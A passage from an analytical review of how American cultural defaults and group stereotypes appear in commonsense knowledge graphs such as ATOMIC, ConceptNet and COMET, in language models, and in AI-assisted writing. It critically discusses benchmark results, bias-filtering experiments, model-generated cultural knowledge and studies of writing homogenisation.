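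Models have clearly become better at answering questions about customs in a named country, at least when the questions are multiple-choice. In 2023, no model in FORK answered more than 64% of the two-option questions about other countries correctly, and in 2024 GPT-4 scored 53% or lower for Iran and Kenya. The best models now score above 90% on comparable tests, though the exact differences should be read cautiously because the tests use different questions. Models that researchers have tested for an American default still show it. It is less certain whether the default is equally strong in the leading commercial models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured some regions in Madhusudan and colleagues' Indian survey, but that preference is not an American default.

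The *BLEnD* questions could help fill this gap, because each option comes from a different place. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) already uses versions of them with the country's name removed. Researchers could measure the default directly by running such versions on the leading models and counting which country's answer each model picks. Given the results of Arif and colleagues, they should also ask the questions without options.

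### Is an American default a mistake?

A developer could reply that the American answer is a sensible guess about somebody who writes in English. Most English speakers live outside the United States, but they are spread over many countries with different customs, so the American answer could still suit more users than any other.

This defence would be stronger if models dropped the guess when given evidence against it. RoBERTa-large chose the American option for 70% of FORK's implicit questions about other countries, even though the dish or setting pointed elsewhere. Newer models have a similar problem. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tested models on matters such as currency and temperature units in conversations that hinted at where the user was from. The models could infer the user's background but often didn't use it in their answers. However,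 models do respond to some clues. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), seven models answered 60 questions about taxes, pensions and other public rules with no country named, and they assumed different countries' rules depending on whether the question was in English or Chinese.

Even a well-informed guess is not always better than asking. Suppose the American answer is right for a share *q* of users, a wrong answer costs a user *w*, and having to answer a question first costs *a*. Guessing then costs (1 − *q*)*w* on average, and asking costs *a*, if the model knows the answer for every country. Asking is better when

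*a* < (1 − *q*)*w*

If 80% of users are American, a model should prompt the user for the relevant country when a wrong answer would be more than five times as bad as the inconvenience of an extra question. A user asking when to serve soup would probably prefer an immediate answer, but one asking whether a bank deposit is safe would not mind saying where the bank is.

The formula slightly overstates the value of asking users where they live, because the model may not know the answer for the country they name. If it is likely to be wrong about Morocco, learning that the user lives there helps less. The formula also doesn't account for who has to do the extra work. Arif and colleagues point out that people outside the English-speaking countries have to supply context that others can leave out. Someone in Nairobi may have to do this in every conversation, and will do it only if they notice that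 the model has assumed another country.

A simpler remedy is for the model to still assume an American setting but say so. "In the United States, you would normally leave a tip" is only four words longer than the same advice without the country, and a reader in Tokyo can see that it may not apply. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models answer requests for information, includes this in its marking. If nothing in a question points to the United States, an answer loses credit for relying on American agencies, laws or dollar limits, unless it clearly states that the information is specific to the United States or tells the user to check local rules.

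A model can also give answers for several countries at once. This suits emergency numbers, because a short list takes seconds to read and asking which country the user is in would waste time. Tan and colleagues tried a more elaborate version for questions about food, festivals and manners. Five copies of a model, each playing a person from a different part of the world, answered the question, read one another's answers and revised their own. Another copy then combined the results. For a question that GPT-4o had answered with roast chicken, the combined answer also included dishes such as *mansaf*, from the Middle East, and *ugali*, from Africa.

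A panel of models judged 86% of the combined answers free of cultural bias, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's ordinary answers. But judgements of this kind are very unreliable. Eight models, each judging the ordinary English answers alone, rated between 10% and 99% of them unbiased. One of the eight, DeepSeek-R1, rated 21% of the combined answers unbiased, compared with 30% of the ordinary ones. The instructions may also make answers vague, since they tell the copies to turn cultural details into general principles. For example, someone planning a dinner in Amman might be told that people everywhere enjoy sharing food, when they need to know about *mansaf*.

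Assuming American customs is defensible for a chatbot when the matter is small or the evidence points to an American user. It becomes a mistake when the answer matters, varies between countries and doesn't say which country it applies to. COMET has fewer ways to avoid that mistake, because it can't ask where an event takes place and its answers don't normally name a country.

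## How the bias passes into later datasets and applications

Few people use ATOMIC or COMET directly. The public encounters their content through other datasets and programs, whose developers used ATOMIC and COMET as ready-made sources of common sense. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) lists conversation systems, storytelling, fantasy games and figurative language among the uses of such graphs and models.

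### Tests, jokes, stories and counselling

Social IQa (2019) is a test of about 38,000 multiple-choice questions about social situations. Mechanical Turk workers turned ATOMIC's events into short scenes with named people, and wrote answers to questions modelled on ATOMIC's relations. The test therefore has the same gaps in its events as ATOMIC, and its writers were probably a similar group. Suppose a guest hands Sari a wrapped present and the question is what Sari will want to do next. Workers in the United States would probably mark "open it" as correct, and a model that followed the Indonesian custom of putting the present aside would lose the point. A developer who compared models by such scores would prefer models that followed American customs.

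A sarcasm generator by Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020) reverses the sentiment of a sentence and uses COMET to find a situation that clashes with it. Sarcasm works only on readers who share the expectation it contradicts, so a joke built on an American expectation could fall flat elsewhere. To generate stories, Guan and colleagues further trained GPT-2 on sentences made from ConceptNet and ATOMIC. Kearns and colleagues' work on health counselling was at an earlier stage. They collected example dialogues through a "Wizard of Oz" interface, in which a person plays the part of the machine. A wrong assumption would matter more in counselling than in a joke. A system built on American assumptions about funerals, for instance, might misjudge a Hindu client on the sixth day of mourning.

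These are possibilities, and there is little evidence of how often American defaults reach the users of such programs. The closest evidence is Bhatia and Shwartz's experiment with questions about images, in which COMET's inferences slightly lowered accuracy on South Asian and African scenes.

### Prejudice in ConceptNet and in models trained on it

The evidence is better for another kind of bias, prejudice about social groups. Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, looked for it in ConceptNet and in GenericsKB, a collection of general statements taken from websites. They used 329 words for people of a particular origin, religion, gender or profession. One triple in ConceptNet links "lawyer" to "dishonest", and a sentence in GenericsKB describes Chinese people as very reclusive.

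The researchers turned more than 100,000 ConceptNet triples into sentences, added about 30,000 sentences from GenericsKB, and ran two programs on them. The first measures sentiment, or how positive or negative the overall wording is. The second measures regard, or how good or bad the sentence makes the group look. The researchers hid the group's name from both programs so that the programs' own biases would not affect the result. They then calculated the percentages of negative and positive statements about each group, and used the variance of these percentages across groups to measure how unequally each resource portrays them.

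A sentiment program rated 4.5% of the statements in ConceptNet as positive or negative, and a regard program rated 3.4% that way. In GenericsKB, the figures were 36.5% and 38.6%. These figures include flattering statements, such as that British people are brilliant, so they don't measure prejudice in the ordinary sense. The programs also make many mistakes. When Mechanical Turk workers labelled some of the ConceptNet statements as a check, the regard program marked about twice as many of them hostile as the workers did, and the sentiment program marked about half as many.

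Mehrabi and colleagues then tested two models. They gave the version of COMET trained on ConceptNet each of the 329 words with each of 34 relations, and collected ten answers for each combination. The answers included claims that Muslims cause terrorism and that Mexicans cause poverty. On average, about 25% of COMET's statements about religious groups had negative regard. They also gave Guan's story generator about 3,000 opening sentences, and for some religious groups up to 60% of the sentences it wrote were negative.

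In ConceptNet, the percentages for religious groups stay below about 16%, so the models look more biased than the graph. Part of the increase may come from the test, since COMET had to generate something that each group "causes" even if ConceptNet has no such triple. The models' pretraining text may also have contributed.

As a remedy, the researchers removed every triple that either program had marked as positive or negative and retrained COMET on the rest, which helps to separate these sources.

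| Share of COMET's answers | Trained on all triples | Trained on filtered triples |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, according to the sentiment program | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Neutral, according to the regard program | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Neutral, according to human raters | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Valid, according to human raters | 55.8% | 49.9% |

Human raters noticed an improvement after the triples were filtered, but the two programs measured almost none, and the answers became less accurate. Filtering should have removed most of the loaded answers if the triples had been their main source. Some prejudice therefore seems to pass from the graph to the model, but a larger part probably comes from the pretraining text or from triples that the filter missed.

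The study concerns opinions about social groups, so it can't show how strongly American defaults pass from a graph to a model.

### GPT-3 as the author

In 2021, West and colleagues used GPT-3 instead of crowdworkers to write commonsense data. They took 100 events from ATOMIC-2020, showed GPT-3 ten of them at a time, and had it continue the list until they had 165,000 new events. For each event, a smaller version of GPT-3 then wrote ten answers for each of seven relations, including what PersonX needs to do first. Removing duplicates left 6.5 million triples. West and colleagues estimated the cost at about $6,000, compared with $40,000 for the same relations in ATOMIC-2020.

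GPT-3 made more mistakes than the workers had, so the researchers added a filter. Mechanical Turk workers judged 10,000 of the triples, and the researchers used these judgements to train a program, which they call the critic, to predict which triples people would accept. They then scored the whole graph with the critic and discarded the lowest-scoring triples. Human raters judged samples of the results.

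| Graph | Triples | Accepted | Rejected | Too unfamiliar to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC-2020, same seven relations | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 11.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-3, no filter | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 18.7% | 2.8% |
| GPT-3, light filter | 5.1 million | 88.4% | 9.5% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3, strictest filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.8% |

Raters also accepted more answers from a version of COMET trained on the strictly filtered graph (87.5%) than from the older version trained on the workers' triples (81.5%) or from GPT-3 itself (73.3%).

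The workers still influenced the data after they were replaced, because the example events came from them and other workers on the same platform provided the ratings used to train the critic. In ATOMIC, one person's answer was enough for an unusual custom to be included, but the critic applies the raters' typical judgement to every triple. Its training also counted "too unfamiliar to judge" as not accepted. By the figures in the table, the strictest filter kept about 47% of the triples that raters would accept, but only about 11% of those they would find unfamiliar.

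The second percentage is rough because it is based on about nine triples in the filtered sample. Some of the unfamiliar triples may have been nonsense or technical terms. But a true statement about a Yoruba naming ceremony could also be removed for being unfamiliar, without anyone noticing.

West and colleagues report no ratings by culture. They report that the new graph is more varied than ATOMIC-2020, but they measured wording and how predictable the text is, and a graph could do well on both while describing only American life.

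### Asking a model about named cultures

In *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*, Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024) also generated statements with a language model, but prompted it to specify whose customs it was describing. Their method, MANGO, gives GPT-3.5 either a concept, such as chopsticks, or a culture, such as Japan, and requests statements that contrast two or more cultures. Any new culture or concept in the output becomes the starting point for another request. The starting lists came from ConceptNet and the researchers' earlier collection, CANDLE. After filtering about 580,000 raw statements and merging those that meant the same thing, they had 167,000 statements about roughly 11,000 cultural groups, for $112 in fees.

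MANGO lists tipping as expected in the United States and uncommon in Japan, so unlike ATOMIC, it labels American customs as American. But it still covers the United States far more than any other country, with 9,097 statements, compared with 4,597 about Japan and 3,670 about India. Some of the difference may arise because GPT-3.5, which generated the statements, was asked for contrasts between cultures and can use the United States as the comparison when the question is about another country.

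Mechanical Turk workers rated 300 statements on a scale from 0 to 2. MANGO averaged 1.53 for cultural relevance and 1.61 for avoiding stereotypes, compared with 1.42 and 1.54 for CANDLE. Nguyen and colleagues don't break the ratings down by culture, so readers can't tell which cultures MANGO handles worst. The raters might not have been able to tell either, since they reported being unfamiliar with the culture in about a fifth of cases and had instructions to look it up online.

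The researchers also tried the statements in a dialogue system. In one example, John, an American, is paying for dinner with his friend Kenji in Tokyo. The bill is 8,000 yen and John says he will leave 10,000. When asked to write Kenji's reply, GPT-3.5 has him thank John for "a very generous tip". When the researchers put MANGO's statement about tipping in Japan before the same request, Kenji tells John that 8,000 yen is enough and there is no need to tip.

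The researchers chose this example, so it can't show how common the error is, and the system was GPT-3.5 rather than COMET. GPT-3.5 had also generated the statement that corrected the reply, so it could describe the Japanese custom when asked about it but still wrote an American ending for a dinner in Tokyo.

In a wider test, Nguyen and colleagues compared replies with and without MANGO's statements for GPT-3.5, Bard and a Mistral model, using 100 scenes for each. Raters preferred the replies with the statements for all three models. When GPT-3.5 wrote whole conversations, they favoured the version with statements only slightly, by 44.7% of judgements to 40.7%. MANGO and CANDLE did equally well when compared directly. The search for relevant statements may limit the gains. For a scene in which a visitor to Korea pats a friend on the back, the search returned a statement about how to beckon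 politely as the best match.

The graph that Tonga and colleagues extracted from GPT-4o has a different structure. Their program takes an if-then statement, asks GPT-4o for the steps in between and for what happens next, and repeats this three times. This produces chains, which suit customs that follow an order, such as the stages of an Indonesian wedding. The country with the weakest results depends on the measure. Indonesia had the lowest share of correct statements in both English and the local language (70.7% in Indonesian), while the Arabic statements about Egypt were the least specific to their country. Japan did worst on chains, with raters finding only 42.9% of its English chains coherent, compared with 96.1% for Egypt.

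The wide range in coherence probably reflects differences in how strict the raters were as well as in how good the chains were. But the weakness in Arabic fits other evidence. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) reports that AI-written stories about India had more culturally specific detail in English than in Indian languages.

Tonga and colleagues gave smaller models statements or chains from the graph to help them answer multiple-choice questions. On questions about Indonesia, average accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. On questions about the Arab world, the change ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.4. Those questions cover 13 countries and the graph covers only Egypt, so a model might have received an Egyptian custom as help with a question about Morocco. Several models also scored about 34% with or without help, roughly what they would get by guessing among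 three options.

The chains helped more with stories. Raters scored the cultural relevance of English stories from 1 to 10, and the chains raised the average by 1.3 to 2.4 points for Egypt, 0.3 to 1.3 for China and 0.4 to 0.8 for Indonesia, depending on the model. A story can score higher by including more customs, and the score doesn't measure whether the story is clichéd.

### What happens to people's own writing

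*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) examines what people write when a model helps them, whereas the studies above all judge what models write. The participants were 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own country all their lives. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans were randomly assigned to see suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and the others wrote without suggestions.

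GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. Indian participants accepted 25% of the model's suggestions, compared with 19% for Americans. About half of the text in the Indians' finished essays came from the model.

To measure style, the researchers turned each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then calculated how similar the lists were. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a small to moderate difference of 0.44 standard deviations. The reported significance is too high because the test treated 6,960 pairs of essays as independent when they came from only 118 people.

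Indian and American writing can become more similar because either group changes. Indians who used suggestions wrote more like Americans who had none, by 0.22 standard deviations. Americans who used suggestions also wrote more like Indians who had none, by 0.12. Much of the effect is therefore that suggestions make writing more alike in general, and the pull towards American style in particular is arguably only the difference between the two figures, about a tenth of a standard deviation.

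The emails changed more. Without suggestions, a program could tell Indian from American emails 82.9% of the time. With suggestions, its accuracy fell to 60.0%, compared with the 55% it would have scored by always answering "Indian".

There is less evidence that suggestions changed what people wrote about. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, and none of the 24 without. Indian public figures appeared in 44% of the essays with suggestions and 54% of those without. With so few people, both differences could be due to chance. The researchers also found that essays about Diwali written without GPT-4o mentioned details such as the worship of the goddess Laxmi, while those written with it had more about family gatherings and happiness. They illustrate this loss of detail with selected pairs of essays but don't count how often it occurred.

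The Indian participants benefited too, since they finished in 35% less time with suggestions. Americans saved 30%.

Using a model built in India may not solve the problem. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment with 115 Indian users, in which suggestions from both an Indian model and a global one made writing more Western or more exotic. The researchers also tested six Indian models on surveys of values and questions about customs, and none matched Indian answers better than the global models did. Some of the six are global models with further training on Indian languages. The researchers blame a shortage of Indian cultural material, especially in pretraining.

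AI drafts don't always move people's writing towards American norms. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a boss in their own language. They wrote the first alone. For the other two, they were given a complete draft they could edit, one direct and one indirect. The researchers counted signs of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies and softened requests. The table shows the average change from the first email, in signs per 100 words.

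| Writers | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

The Americans' writing changed at least as much as that of the Japanese. Between 87% and 95% of the words in people's final emails came from the drafts, so a draft far from their usual style was bound to produce a large change. This mostly explains the finding Sakai and colleagues emphasise, that drafts have the largest effect when they clash with the writer's own culture.

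The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in offices. The researchers picked the pairs of drafts with the greatest contrast, and analysed only people who had asked for both drafts, which left out 36% of the Americans. Models also write less directly when given Japanese instructions, with 10.5 signs of indirectness per 100 words, compared with 7.8 for English instructions. A Japanese employee would therefore normally get a more suitable draft than the direct ones in the test.

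These researchers did not measure the harms that worry them most. Sakai and colleagues fear that a blunt email could damage a working relationship, and that people who receive many such emails will gradually change how they write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha compare the spread of Western style to colonialism. Both experiments measured a change in texts written within a single session. No boss received any of the emails, and neither experiment tested whether people wrote differently afterwards without the model.

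Telling people about a model's values can reduce how much of its text they use. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) repeated the earlier design with 149 people in India and the United States, but showed some of them a chart of the AI's values before they wrote. The share of AI text in those participants' essays fell by an average of 20%. The chart was based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 international survey questions on subjects such as trust and religion. Most of the suggestions people saw were unrelated to those values, so the chart probably worked as a general reminder that the model's output reflects particular values.
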